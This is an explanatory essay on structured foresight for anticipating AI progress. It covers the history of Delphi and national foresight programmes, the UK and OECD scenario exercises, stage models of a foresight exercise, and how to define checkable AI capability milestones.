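# Structured Foresight Methods for Anticipating Progress in AI Capabilities

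## What foresight is and how governments came to use it

Structured foresight is an organised process for exploring several possible futures to inform present decisions. A group chooses the decision it wants to inform, collects data and expert opinion, works out several ways things could go, and considers what each would mean for that decision. Governments developed most of the methods, first for defence and later for deciding which research to fund. They now also use them to ask what AI systems will be able to do and by when.

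AI is a difficult subject for foresight because decisions about it take months or years to prepare, and AI systems change faster than that. The British government has had this problem. In 2025 the Government Office for Science, which advises the prime minister and cabinet, published a set of scenarios for AI in 2030. On 15 June 2026 it replaced them with *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026). The office says it did so because, since 2023, AI capabilities have "advanced dramatically", investment and adoption have grown considerably, and the geopolitical landscape has shifted. The new text also has an annex of changes "since the April 2024 report". If that report is the one published in 2025, the first set of scenarios was at least eight months old when it was published, and it was replaced less than eighteen months later. This can happen even if nobody is slow, because it takes time to consult experts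 across government, universities and industry and to clear a document for publication.

### One question, two kinds of answer

A forecast is a statement of what will happen, or of how likely it is, precise enough for someone to score it later. It often covers a single question. Foresight is the broader process described above, and it usually produces several possible futures and some view of what to do about them.

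Suppose a forecaster is asked whether, by the end of 2030, an AI system will be able to complete unaided a software project that takes a skilled engineer a year. Someone must first specify which projects count, how many attempts the system gets, who judges the result and what counts as aid. The forecaster can then answer "60 per cent", and early in 2031 anyone can check what happened. A single outcome is weak evidence of whether 60 per cent was a good forecast, but if the forecaster has made a hundred forecasts at 60 per cent, about sixty should have come true, and a number far from sixty would suggest that the forecaster's probabilities are unreliable.

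A foresight team might instead describe one 2030 in which such systems exist and cost little, another in which they exist but two companies control them, and a third in which progress stalled in 2027. It would then take a decision that a ministry faces now, such as how many programmers the state should train, and see how each option fares in all three. Official exercises take the same approach. The UK Government Office for Science has five scenarios, called Slow Burn, Open Frontier, Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy and Take-Off. *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026), written for the OECD, the intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries, sets out four, covering both faster and slower progress. Neither set singles out one scenario as the most likely. The Government Office for Science's earlier *AI 2030 Scenarios Report*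 describes the aim as finding a course of action that can withstand a range of future conditions.

One obvious objection to a set of scenarios is that it can hardly turn out wrong. Whatever 2030 brings will resemble one of the five or some mixture of them, and the Government Office for Science says in advance that the future may involve elements of all. The disclaimer that scenarios "are not predictions" is also not quite right, because choosing five plausible futures means judging others too unlikely to include. Straight after the disclaimer, the Office states that it is "clear that AI will have a profound impact by 2030", which is a prediction, though one that nobody could score.

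However, a minister who trusts a forecast of 60 per cent still does not know what to do about the other 40. A good forecast reduces uncertainty, but it does not show which policies would work across the outcomes that remain possible. Scenarios can also direct attention to outcomes that an unstructured discussion would miss. Avin (2024), in *Exploring Artificial Intelligence Futures*, borrows the biologist Drew Endy's phrase "the half pipe of doom" for debates that swing between utopia and catastrophe and skip the large space in between. A contrasting set of scenarios makes a group spend some time on that space. The objection therefore seems to be a reason for using both methods, since forecasts are among the evidence that a foresight team can collect, and scenarios often raise questions worth forecasting.

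European researchers agreed around the turn of the century to distinguish "foresight" from "forecasting", but people in many other regions kept using the words interchangeably, according to *Foresight*, a history of the field from the Fraunhofer Institute for Systems and Innovation Research in Germany (Cuhls, Dönitz and colleagues, 2024). Older documents with "forecast" in the title may therefore describe what a European would call foresight.

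### The basic vocabulary

The example question illustrates three of the field's terms. The finished project is a milestone, a defined achievement by an AI system that people can verify. The planning horizon is how far ahead an exercise extends, in this case to the end of 2030. The task horizon is a separate measure devised by METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI models. It is the length of task that a model completes at a given success rate (50 per cent unless otherwise stated), measured by the time a skilled human would need. The example question is roughly whether the task horizon for software will reach one year within a planning horizon of a little over four years.

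Expert elicitation is a structured procedure for drawing quantified judgements from experts and combining them. The Delphi method does this in repeated anonymous rounds, with the group's answers and reasons shared between rounds. Horizon scanning is the systematic search for early signs of change. *A brief guide to Futures thinking and foresight* (Government Office for Science, 2025) adds to this definition that the search should extend beyond the parliamentary term. A scenario is a coherent account of one possible future, usually one of a contrasting set. Calibration, which the hundred forecasts above test, is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events occur.

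### From RAND to Japan's national surveys

Delphi came out of the Cold War. Olaf Helmer, Norman Dalkey and others developed the method in the 1950s and 1960s at the RAND Corporation, a research organisation in Santa Monica that was founded in 1948 and did much of its early work for the American military. A photograph from those years, INFORMS's *Norman C. Dalkey oversees a Delphi Experiment*, shows the participants in separate cubicles, so that no one's opinion can sway a neighbour's. According to *The Delphi Technique*, the first notable use of the method was in a project that the US Air Force paid for.

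RAND's researchers hoped Delphi would produce a single answer. *An Experimental Application of the DELPHI Method to the Use of Experts* (Dalkey and Helmer, 1963) gives the method's purpose as obtaining "the most reliable opinion consensus of a group of experts". Dalkey's *DELPHI* places the method within the "Advice Community", his term for the in-house advisers and outside consultants who supply predictions and analyses to government and industry.

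This search for the one most likely future was typical of the period. According to Cuhls and colleagues, the pioneers assumed that human development followed a linear path, driven mainly by science and technology, and tried to predict that path accurately. Prediction dominated from the 1950s to the 1970s. People began exploring several possible futures in the 1960s, partly under pressure from citizens' movements worried about the risks of technology, but this approach took decades to become the norm.

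Japan was the first country to run Delphi surveys regularly, following a single broad American study that RAND completed in 1964. Japan's Science and Technology Agency held its first survey in 1971 and repeated the exercise about every five years "to provide direction for technology development from a long-term perspective", according to *The 5th Technology Forecast Survey* by the government's National Institute of Science and Technology Policy (NISTEP). NISTEP took charge of the surveys with the fifth, which looked thirty years ahead and asked experts about 108 topics in materials and processing and 74 in agriculture, forestry and fisheries, among other fields.

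The series is still running. About 5,300 experts took part in the eleventh survey, in 2019, and the invitation to the twelfth from NISTEP (2024) groups AI with information technology, analytics and services as one of eight fields. The surveys' stated purpose was once to give technology a direction. For the eleventh, NISTEP instead wanted to supply material for debate about the next national science plan, and argued that policy had to respond flexibly to an uncertain future.

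Large Delphi surveys nearly vanished outside Japan after Harold Sackman severely criticized them in 1975, although Cuhls and colleagues think his criticism applied more to how people ran the surveys than to the method itself.

### Choosing research priorities

Foresight revived as a way for governments to decide which research to fund. *Foresight in Science*, published in 1984 by the British science-policy researchers John Irvine and Ben Martin, compared how several countries looked ahead when making these decisions. Martin later defined technology foresight by this purpose, as a systematic attempt to look into the longer-term future to identify the areas of strategic research and the emerging generic technologies likely to bring the greatest economic and social benefits.

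Cuhls and colleagues credit Irvine and Martin's comparison with starting the wave of national programmes that grew in the early 1990s. Germany repeated the Japanese exercise first, and Britain, France and South Korea followed. Rivalry was part of the reason, as other governments saw Japan as both a feared competitor and a model, and wanted to learn how it shaped its technological future.

Britain's Technology Foresight Programme shows most clearly what a government hoped to get from foresight and what it got. The initial argument for it was that Britain did about 5 per cent of the world's science and so had to choose which areas to pursue. A white paper announced the programme in May 1993. The next month the minister responsible, William Waldegrave, told the House of Commons that it would help the government set priorities for spending on science and technology, and would create a partnership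 between science and industry. He also promised that Whitehall would not dominate the programme and would simply act as "the secretariat for the process" (Hansard, 1993).

The main work began in 1994. According to a parliamentary question of October 1993 in Hansard (1993), the launch was on 13 September of that year, when ministers were still holding consultative seminars. Fifteen panels, each covering one sector of the economy, considered the trends of the next ten to twenty years and which research would best address them. They consulted thousands of people, partly through a compulsory Delphi survey, and made more than 360 recommendations in 1995. A steering group added 27 priorities that cut across sectors, including "communicating with machines".

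Two years later the Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology (POST), which briefs MPs, reviewed the results in *Science Shaping the Future?* (1997). The programme succeeded in building networks, and there was wide agreement that barriers had come down between academics and industrialists, between disciplines, and between companies. Its effect on research priorities was disputed. The government's science office claimed a large influence on the research councils, which distribute public research money, and pointed to the share of their budgets that went to foresight topics. POST thought that most of this spending would have happened anyway and that the programme had made a difference only at the margins. POST's reading seems safer. The overlap between budgets and foresight topics is weak evidence of influence, because a research council would find it hard to spend money on anything that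 none of the programme's 360 recommendations covered.

The Delphi survey divided opinion. Respondents had to judge statements such as one that handwriting recognition would exceed 99 per cent word accuracy, a recognisable AI milestone. Many found the procedure cumbersome, and the panels made little use of the answers. Funding for follow-up work was also short. A new fund, Foresight Challenge, had £40 million over three years and could support 24 of the more than 500 applications it received in its first round.

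POST noticed another problem, which matters most for AI. Being left off the priority lists could ruin a field's chances of support, and nanotechnology was not on them. Even panel members admitted that the process of making the lists was somewhat subjective and depended on who sat on the panel and how much time there was. Technologies kept advancing in the meantime, so a fund that accepted only the listed topics would limit the agenda to what people could see in 1994 or earlier. POST proposed reassessing the priorities continuously, while the programme planned a second full round at the end of the decade.

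### Policies for several futures

In 1985 the American futurist Joseph Coates had already described a different purpose for foresight, which was to make policies "more appropriate, more flexible, and more robust" as circumstances change. He insisted that it was only a step in planning. On this view, having a correct list matters less than having a policy that still works if the list is wrong.

Government foresight units today mostly describe foresight as Coates did. The futures team at the Government Office for Science wants all civil servants to routinely consider future change and uncertainty in their advice. Its toolkit offers seven combinations of methods for common needs. Two are for testing policy options against scenarios. Another is for finding gaps in knowledge so that officials can decide what to investigate first, which is what remains of priority-setting. The interest in networks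 has also survived, and the toolkit tells officials that the discussions during an exercise are often as important as its outputs. For AI, the Government Office for Science developed five scenarios with the science ministry and the AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI. It hopes that departments will use them as a "shared baseline". Shared assumptions may well be useful even if none of the scenarios comes true, because they let ministries see where their plans conflict.

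The OECD has a Strategic Foresight Unit in the office of its secretary-general, and a community through which government foresight teams learn from one another. The unit helps to run an Expert Group on AI Futures, whose co-chairs include the computer scientist Stuart Russell. The OECD's working methods for the group call for a 90-minute meeting every six to eight weeks, or between ten and thirteen hours a year. That is little time for a subject that changes this quickly, though members may also answer questionnaires and review drafts between meetings.

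The group's remit is to help governments write forward-looking AI policy, and it uses scenarios to do so. But the OECD's list of what the group should provide begins with insight into "key milestones for possible future developments in advanced AI systems". A milestone is useful to a government only if officials can tell when a system has reached it, so the group needs to word its milestones as carefully as a forecaster would.

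## The stages of a foresight exercise

A foresight exercise includes work before and after the expert discussion. Three models published between 1999 and 2003 divide the process into stages, and each covers one part more fully than the others do.

*A simple guide to successful foresight* (Horton, 1999) divides a foresight exercise into three phases: inputs, foresight, and outputs and action. Horton wrote for organisations that wanted foresight to be valuable and not just interesting, so the last phase includes acting on the results as well as reporting them.

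In 2002 Ian Miles, a British researcher on innovation, added stages to the beginning and end of the process. His five stages are pre-foresight, recruitment, generation, action and renewal. In pre-foresight the organisers agree on what the exercise is for, and in recruitment they find people to take part. Generation is the thinking itself. In renewal they assess whether the exercise worked and decide when to repeat it.

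Joseph Voros, an Australian futures researcher, expanded the middle of the process in *A generic foresight process framework* (2003). His stages are inputs, analysis, interpretation, prospection, outputs and strategy. Suppose AI models' scores on a programming test have doubled in a year. In analysis, the team confirms the increase. In interpretation, it looks for the cause, which might be that the models write better code or that the test's problems leaked into their training data. It waits until prospection to consider what might happen next. A team that goes straight from the scores to scenarios may base every scenario on a leaked test. Voros also separated outputs, the options the team hands over, from strategy, which is what the client decides to do.

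### Eight stages from purpose to renewal

The three models fit together as a sequence of eight stages, though a team will often go back a stage when it learns something.

A foresight exercise begins with the team establishing which decision it will inform, who will make that decision and by when. The team writes this down in a short brief, which the client approves. Teams can easily skip this step because a topic such as "the future of AI" can feel like a purpose. If they do, they will probably produce a report that people find interesting but nobody has to act on.

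The team then sets the scope and planning horizon, and lists defined questions and exclusions. Without these, participants answer different questions under the same name. This has happened with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with human-level or greater ability across a broad range of tasks. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), most forecasting methods mainly predict when a system will first demonstrate a capability, and fewer predict when people will deploy it or when it will transform society. This mismatch causes some of the apparent disagreement between technical and economic forecasts.

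When choosing participants, it helps to list the perspectives the exercise needs before any names, because a team that starts with names tends to invite people it already knows. This stage produces a list of participants that notes their interests and any missing perspectives. If the team skips it, one group's assumptions can pass for expert opinion. According to the OECD, a member of its Expert Group on AI Futures raised this concern in June 2024. The member wanted a wider survey focused on academia and civil society, since people in the private sector already give advice regularly.

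In the data-gathering stage, organisers collect evidence for every participant to see, such as measured trends, earlier forecasts and early signs of change. The Government Office for Science recommends starting with existing trends and scenarios, but warns that these were often designed to answer a specific question. Without shared evidence, participants fall back on what they already know. Some members of the OECD group suspected that this had happened in their 2023 survey, where familiar subjects such as AI safety seemed to score more strongly.

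For elicitation, the team decides how to word the questions, whether the answers are anonymous and how many rounds to hold. It should collect each person's judgement and reasons. If the team relies on open discussion instead, the most senior or confident person can set the group's view, and nobody can later tell how much the others disagreed. The OECD survey covered 131 possible risks, benefits and policy solutions, and members scored each from 0 to 10 for importance and for actionability, meaning how much a group of like-minded governments could do about it. The organisers also calculated the variance of the scores, which distinguishes an average of 5 where everyone answered 5 from one where half answered 0 and half answered 10.

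Synthesis turns the judgements into something the client can use, such as a probability, a ranking or a set of scenarios. The main choice is the rule for combining them. The OECD drew its desirable and undesirable futures from items that were in the top fifth for importance and the upper half for actionability. This rule excludes grave risks that governments can do little about. Members had asked the OECD to make clear that low actionability did not mean low priority, but the rule had much the same effect as giving those items low priority. Skipping synthesis altogether is worse, because a client given separate opinions can choose whichever ones suit them.

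To link the results to decisions, the team compares the client's options and writes a plan that names who will do what and by when, so that someone is responsible for acting on the findings. The plan may include triggers, which are observable events that everyone agrees in advance will prompt a decision or a review.

Finally, renewal means setting a date for the next round, deciding what would justify an earlier one, and checking the old forecasts against events. Without this step, people keep citing a document after its assumptions have failed. In AI, assumptions can fail quickly, as the British government found with its first set of scenarios for 2030.

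### How purpose changes the design

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a series of steps on its own. A labour ministry, an AI company's safety team and a research funder could all have reason to ask when AI agents will succeed half the time at software projects that take a skilled person one month, but they would need different exercises.

| | Testing a policy | Setting a safety threshold | Allocating research money |
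|---|---|---|---|
| Decision | How many programmers to train | When to require stronger safeguards | Which fields to fund |
| Planning horizon | The life of the policy, often five to ten years | The time it takes to build the safeguards, often months | The time from grant to useful results, often ten years or more |
| Participants | Employers, teachers, economists, AI researchers | People who test AI systems, security specialists, safeguard engineers | Researchers from many fields, users of research, funders |
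| Main output | How each option fares in contrasting futures | A measurable capability level, with a warning level below it | A ranked or balanced list of topics |
| Costliest mistake | Omitting a future in which the policy fails | Noticing the capability too late | Excluding a field that no panel member understood |

A vague date is enough for the ministry if its policy works whether the agents arrive early or late. But it needs to know about prices and adoption, because an agent that exists only in a laboratory does not affect how many programmers employers hire. The Government Office for Science's toolkit includes a version of policy testing for when time is short.

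For the safety team, the early end of the forecast matters most. Suppose experts see a 10 per cent chance that the capability arrives by the end of 2027 and a 50 per cent chance that it arrives by the end of 2028, and that the safeguards take nine months to build. If the team plans around the 50 per cent date, it can start at the end of March 2028, but it has an even chance of being late. To cut that chance to 10 per cent, it has to start a year earlier, at the end of March 2027.

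A threshold also needs a measure that tracks the danger. Risk thresholds were already in dispute when members of the OECD group wanted to work on them in 2024. Thresholds are often set as an amount of computing power, and outside experts argued that such figures were arbitrary. A team that sets a threshold therefore has to spend much of its effort linking what it can measure to the harm it wants to prevent, whereas the ministry could work with a rough link.

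The research funder has to compare many topics, so it needs a common scale. The OECD's 131-item survey is close to what a funder would want, because members scored every item on the same two scales. It would be a poor basis for a safety threshold because, as members pointed out, it dealt much more with AI's impact than with the speed of progress. The OECD left timing to a later exercise, which it developed with the forecasting company Hypermind. The plan was to compare the experts' probabilities with those of superforecasters, people with strong forecasting records.

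### How the OECD group narrowed its scope

The OECD group began with a broad subject and narrowed it over about eighteen months. By June 2024 the group had more than 65 members, too many for everyone to contribute fully in a meeting, and several suggested forming sub-groups. The co-chairs proposed that the second year's work should be "narrow, deep, and unique", meaning it should stick to areas where the OECD had an advantage over other bodies.

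Members disagreed about whether AGI was such an area. Several wanted a dedicated workstream because some experts and industry leaders were predicting AGI by 2027 or sooner. Others thought AGI already received too much attention. One of them argued that narrower systems could pose tremendous challenges too, and that big technology companies often drove the discussion of AGI to help secure funding. Another member suggested studying "mediocre futures", in which a few capabilities advance dramatically while other things, such as language models' tendency to make things up, stay the same.

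The group discussed scope again on 17 March 2025. According to the OECD (2025), the co-chairs proposed four scenarios for AI capabilities: a plateau, an incremental advance, a substantial advance and a transformative advance. Each scenario would be described in terms of performance on specific tasks, the range of tasks, and continual learning.

Members generally liked the use of scenarios, but several objected that these four varied only in how capable AI became. They said futures could differ just as much in how reliable AI systems were, how few organisations controlled the leading models, how widely people used them and how governments regulated them. Some added that it would be hard to draw policy conclusions without this context. Others replied that scenarios needed a limited set of variables to be rigorous and comparable. Experts also suggested that the capabilities of frontier models,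 the most advanced at a given time, might be easier to predict and assess than their deployment or effects on society.

The proposed compromise was to work in stages. The group would first develop scenarios for frontier capabilities only, and later work could cover how widely people had deployed the systems and who had access to them.

This order makes sense for forecasting because testers can examine a frontier model directly, whereas "society has adopted AI" could mean many things. But the objectors were right about policy. A plan to train programmers would have very different results if agents were cheap than if they were expensive, even if the best agent were equally good in both cases. Capability scenarios alone can therefore settle few policy questions. Safety thresholds are a partial exception, because some dangerous capabilities matter before many people have access to them.

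Members also questioned the target year of 2035. They noted that AI could advance extremely quickly and that policymakers would benefit from information about 2030, and they agreed that considering several dates, such as 2027, 2030 and 2035, would be useful. The scenarios the OECD eventually published look ahead to 2030. Some members doubted that continual learning belonged in the framework, because regular model updates could have many of the same effects, and suggested agency, autonomy or long-term planning instead.

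### Gruetzemacher's holistic framework

A team that has gathered data and consulted experts may have a trend line, a survey and several scenarios, but no obvious way to combine them. *A Holistic Framework for Forecasting Transformative AI* (Gruetzemacher, 2019) proposed a way to do so. Gruetzemacher defined transformative AI as any set of AI technologies that could dramatically reshape social structures or the quality of life. He considered a forecast of dates alone undesirable, and wanted a map of how the technologies might lead to one another.

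The team first collects its inputs. Gruetzemacher considered indicators of progress, surveys, interviews and tech mining more or less essential. Tech mining means using software to search patents and other sources for signs of where a technology is going. The optional inputs are the Delphi method, superforecasters and prediction markets, in which people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens.

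Next, the team makes the map using a method called judgmental distillation mapping. The forecasters show an expert some of the evidence, such as a trend line, and ask whether it is reasonable to expect the trend to continue. An expert who disagrees explains why, and the forecasters can put the objection to other experts. Over several rounds of interviews and questionnaires, they reduce the material to a diagram, typically of six to twenty technologies, with arrows showing cause and effect.

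Experts then estimate arrival dates for the technologies at the start of the map, as ranges with probabilities. The later technologies are too remote to forecast directly, so the team calculates their dates by Monte Carlo simulation. A computer randomly picks a date for each early technology according to the experts' probabilities, then follows the arrows to get dates for the later ones. It repeats this many times, and the spread of the resulting dates is the forecast.

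The same expert estimates can produce very different forecasts, depending on how the team draws the arrows between technologies. Suppose that an agent for month-long projects needs a reliable memory and the ability to find its own mistakes. Experts give the first a 60 per cent chance of arriving by the end of 2028 and the second a 50 per cent chance. Assume that the two are independent. If the agent needs both, the chance of having them by then is 0.6 × 0.5, or 30 per cent. If either one is enough, the chance is 1 − (0.4 × 0.5), or 80 per cent. The assumption of independence matters too. If a single breakthrough would probably deliver both abilities, the 30 per cent could rise to as much as 50.

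The results go to planners and forecasters. The planners add the economic, political and social factors that the map leaves out. Gruetzemacher thought they could do this without AI experts. They then write three or four broad scenarios, suitable for officials and the public, and a more detailed network of smaller ones. They can also use a role-playing game to train decision-makers and refine the scenarios. Meanwhile, the forecasters use what they have learned to update the indicators and choose new questions. The cycle then repeats, perhaps once a year.

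Gruetzemacher acknowledged that the process takes a lot of money, expertise and experts' time, and that whoever runs it has considerable room to impose their own judgement. A technology may also arrive by a route that is not on the map. The sample map in his paper, an illustration with made-up inputs, shows natural language understanding and adaptive learning as separate technologies. Large language models have since improved at many different abilities together, which separate boxes would make easy to miss.

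Gruetzemacher later tried the approach himself in his doctoral dissertation, *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2020), which reports a survey, interviews, an analysis of publications and a Delphi exercise, and demonstrates two new mapping techniques. He described it as the first study he knew of to demonstrate a holistic forecasting framework in any context. The dissertation is good evidence that the parts of the approach are workable, but weaker evidence that the forecasts are accurate. In 2019 he had proposed testing accuracy by including questions that would resolve within one to three years, so that the method could build a track record.

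The Delphi exercise also led to a research agenda, which Gruetzemacher and colleagues (2020) presented in *Forecasting AI Progress*. They listed checking forecasts and making them useful for action among the highest priorities, and invited other researchers to vary the framework or create new methods. The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a think tank, has since built scenarios for advanced AI with a more pragmatic mixture of methods. It combined an expert group inspired by Delphi with morphological analysis, in which researchers list every combination of the states of several factors and remove the inconsistent ones. The CFG describes the result as a record of how it worked under real constraints, and does not claim that others could replicate it.

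### A design brief for the one-month project

Suppose that in November 2026 a labour ministry asks a small team for advice on training programmers. The details below are invented, but they show the decisions the team would have to make at each stage.

1. Purpose and client. The head of adult training must decide by June 2027 how many places to fund on a three-year programming course that starts in autumn 2028. The exercise is a policy test, and the team will report to her by the end of April.

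2. Scope and planning horizon. The milestone is an AI agent that completes, in half its attempts, software projects that take a skilled person one month, or about 160 working hours. The team also writes rules for which projects count and who judges them. The first students will graduate in 2031, so the planning horizon runs to the end of 2033, when they will have had two years in work. Since the decision depends on deployment, a second question covers when employers will be able to buy such an agent for less than a programmer's monthly wage.

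3. Participants. The team recruits 24 people: eight who build or test AI agents, with no more than two from any company, six who manage software projects, six forecasters with good records, and four labour economists or course directors.

4. Data gathering. By early January everyone receives the same evidence pack. It contains METR's measurements of task horizons, examples of long projects where agents failed, the prices of current agents and data on the hiring of junior programmers. The pack states the weaknesses of each source.

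5. Elicitation. In a two-round Delphi survey, participants give the probability that an agent will reach the milestone by the end of 2027, 2028, 2030 and 2033, with reasons. They do the same for the price question. The team asks for probabilities at fixed dates because someone who thinks the milestone may never arrive can still answer.

6. Synthesis. The team reports the median probability for each date, and shows the full spread in case the panel has split into two camps. It then writes four scenarios by combining early or late arrival of the milestone with fast or slow adoption by employers.

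7. Link to decisions. The ministry compares three options in each scenario: a full intake, a half intake that it can expand later, and a redesigned course with more teaching on how to specify and check an agent's work. It also agrees on a trigger. If an independent tester confirms that an agent has reached the milestone before applications open in January 2028, the ministry will review the size of the intake within a month.

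8. Renewal. The team repeats the questions every six months until the course starts. In each round the participants also forecast a few test results due before the next one, so that the ministry has some evidence of their accuracy before it commits the money.

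## Defining AI milestones that can be checked

The ministry's team in the last example still has to write rules for which software projects count and who judges them. A usable milestone specifies the system or class of systems, the task, the success rate, the human comparison, the permitted cost and tools, the date and the judge. If any of these is missing, two people can disagree in 2028 about whether the same AI system has reached the milestone, and a forecaster's record then depends on which of them scores it.

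### Rewriting "AI can do research"

Experts may readily give a date for "AI can do research" because each can interpret the phrase differently. One might think it happened when software first analysed a data set, while another might require work that deserves a Nobel Prize. The invented example below shows how a team could turn the phrase into a milestone it can check.

The team chooses the task first, since the other choices depend on it. It picks machine learning because the whole experiment can run on a computer. The team wants the task to include deciding which experiments to run, so it rules out reproducing a published paper, although that would be easy to judge. Instead, it collects 40 research questions, each of which scientists have spent about three months on and written up but not yet published. The judges can then compare the AI system's work with a human paper, and the system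 is unlikely to have seen the answer in its training data.

The team must also decide which systems count. It accepts any system that a developer submits for testing, including several models working together. Systems that companies keep private will not count, so the team may record the milestone some time after a private system has reached it. The delay matters little for a policy on training programmers, but a safety team would probably want a different rule.

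The team requires a system to succeed on at least 20 of the 40 questions, with one attempt at each. A developer who could submit the best of ten papers would look far more successful, because a system with a 10 per cent chance of success per attempt has a 65 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in ten (1 − 0.9¹⁰). With only 40 questions, luck also affects the score. A system that truly succeeds half the time would score between 14 and 26 in about 19 out of 20 tests. Using 160 questions would halve that range in percentage terms, but it would be hard to find that many suitable ones.

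This milestone compares the system with the scientists who wrote the original papers, because "human level" alone could mean a student, a typical scientist or the best in the field. The system may search the web and use ordinary software, but nobody may help it once it has the question. Each question may cost no more than $30,000, roughly a scientist's pay for the three months. Without a limit, a company could spend millions on a demonstration that nobody would repeat.

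Finally, an independent body appoints three reviewers for each question and commits to running the test every December. This commitment is easy to forget, and without it the date could pass with no result. The finished milestone reads:

> By 31 December 2028, an AI system submitted for testing will succeed on at least 20 of 40 unpublished machine-learning questions, with one attempt at each, no human help and a limit of $30,000 per question. It succeeds on a question if at least two of three independent reviewers, who do not know which paper the AI wrote, rate its paper at least as good as the scientists' paper.

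This is much narrower than "AI can do research". It omits every other science and the skill of finding a question worth asking. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, RAND's 2026 report, makes the same point about forecasting platforms. These platforms need concrete criteria to settle a question, and the criteria narrow the target, which makes it easier to reach. The RAND report concludes that this probably makes the platforms' dates earlier than those from surveys with broader definitions. A team that reports a date should therefore always include the full wording of the milestone.

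### Capability, deployment and social transformation

The research milestone concerns only what a system can do in a test. The RAND report calls this stage capability and separates it from two others. In deployment, people build the capability into widely used products or workflows. In social transformation, the capability starts to have measurable effects on areas such as productivity, jobs or national security. Each stage needs its own milestone. For deployment, the team could ask when a fifth of the papers at a major conference will report experiments that an AI system designed and ran. For transformation, it could ask when the cost of reaching a given research result will have halved across the field.

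The stages can be far apart. American factories adopted electricity two to four decades before productivity rose across the sector. Software can spread much faster. ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months of its launch, but use alone does not transform an economy. The OECD (2026) estimated how exposed different occupations are to AI, but noted that the actual effects would depend on adoption, regulation, organisational change and social choice.

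It is easy to mistake which milestone a forecast is about. In October 2023, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues asked AI researchers about two similar milestones for the AI Impacts survey *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. The combined answers gave a 50 per cent chance by 2047 of "high-level machine intelligence", defined as unaided machines being able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They gave the same chance by 2116 of "full automation of labour", when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers.

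Both definitions included the instruction "Think feasibility, not adoption," so an occupation would count as automatable even if every employer still used people. The RAND report is therefore wrong to describe the later estimate as one that requires economic deployment as well as capability. The 69 years between these dates do not represent the time it takes to adopt an invention.

If respondents had been consistent, the two dates should have been close together. Occupations consist largely of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation, or nearly so. Grace and colleagues call the gap surprising and do not know what caused it. It may be a framing effect, in which people answer differently depending on how a question presents the same event. The questions also differed in other ways. Only the one about tasks included an instruction to assume that science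 continues without major disruption. Before the question about all occupations, respondents had to consider four particular jobs, including surgeon and truck driver, and then name one that they thought would be among the last to go. Thinking about a hard case may have led them to give later dates. The gap was 75 years in the 2016 survey and 104 in 2022, so it is unlikely to be due to chance in one sample.

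Neither question produced an estimate of adoption, so the survey doesn't support using these figures to predict when AI will affect employment. A labour ministry that misread 2116 as the date when people will actually lose their jobs might conclude that it has most of a century to prepare. If it treated 69 years as a general delay between capability and adoption, it might expect a capability that arrives in 2030 to affect employment in 2099.

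For 39 narrower tasks, such as folding laundry, the survey defined "feasible" to mean that one of the best-resourced laboratories could build the system in less than a year if it chose to. This definition works for collecting opinions but is useless for scoring them, because if no laboratory chooses to build the system, people can disagree indefinitely about whether one could have.

### Three ways to define a capability

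Even a team that asks only about capability can define it in several ways. A score on a benchmark, a standard set of problems for comparing AI systems, seems the easiest to check, but the problems may be faulty. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems with automated tests that check each solution. In February 2026 OpenAI released an audit of 138 of them that models often failed. At least 59.4 per cent of the 138 (about 82 problems, or 16 per cent of the benchmark) had tests that rejected correct solutions, according to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026) and The Decoder's report on the audit. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems during training.

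Suppose a forecaster had predicted that a model would score 95 per cent on this benchmark by the end of 2026. A skilled programmer who had never seen the problems might miss that score because the tests would reject some good solutions, while a model that had memorised the accepted solutions might reach it easily. The milestone would then measure memory more than programming ability.

Correcting errors in a benchmark also changes the milestone. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) describes an update to a mathematics benchmark that addressed errors in 42 per cent of its problems. The hardest tier had 50 problems at launch and has 43 in the new version. A forecast about "90 per cent on FrontierMath Tier 4" needs to name the version and include a rule for what happens if the owner changes the benchmark.

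Even when a benchmark's problems are sound, a model's score can depend on the harness, the software that connects the model to the test. ARC-AGI-3 tests AI systems in unfamiliar interactive environments, all of which people can solve. In September 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, reported two scores for GPT-6 Astra on the same day in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026). The model scored 62.7 per cent with the foundation's standard harness and 99.9 per cent with one that used OpenAI's own features for managing what the model keeps in view. A forecast of 95 per cent by the end of the year would have been right or wrong depending on which harness was used.

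Both scores are valid. The standard harness is better for comparing models because it is the same for every company's model, and the foundation uses that score for comparisons. But the higher score seems more relevant to whether any AI system can solve these environments, because a user could run the model with the software that produced it. A safety team should usually look at the higher score as well, since an attacker would not be limited to the standard harness.

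A rating scale avoids depending on one test. The OECD's AI Capability Indicators rate AI from 1 to 5 in nine areas: language, social interaction, problem solving, creativity, metacognition and critical thinking (roughly, how well a system judges its own reasoning), knowledge and memory, vision, physical manipulation, and robotic intelligence. At level 1, AI can handle problems that researchers solved long ago, and at level 5 it matches every aspect of the human ability. In the OECD's *Overview of current AI capabilities*, experts gave the best systems of November 2024 a 3 for language, creativity, knowledge and vision, and a 2 in the other five areas. Officials can understand these ratings without knowing any benchmarks. The scales also cover abilities that lack good tests, such as social interaction, and they can remain useful after AI systems master today's tests.

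A drawback is that the ratings depend heavily on the raters. The overview requires a system to show "most aspects" of a level reliably, whereas the OECD's *Constructing a framework to measure AI capabilities* describes a system at a given level as able to simulate "all aspects" up to that level. Language models received a 3 for language even though the experts thought the models reasoned poorly, made things up and could not learn as they went along. If a 3 required every aspect, the models would presumably have received a 2.

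The scales are also inconsistent about how hard some problems are. The tendency of language models to make things up should disappear at level 5 on the knowledge scale, but critical evaluation of knowledge appears at level 3 on the metacognition scale. The OECD acknowledges that it may need to harmonise the scales. The ratings also do not describe any single system. The creativity rating of 3 is based on systems such as AlphaZero, which found surprising strategies in board games, while language models are typically at level 2. Anyone forecasting that AI will reach level 4 for creativity should specify whether a specialised program would be enough.

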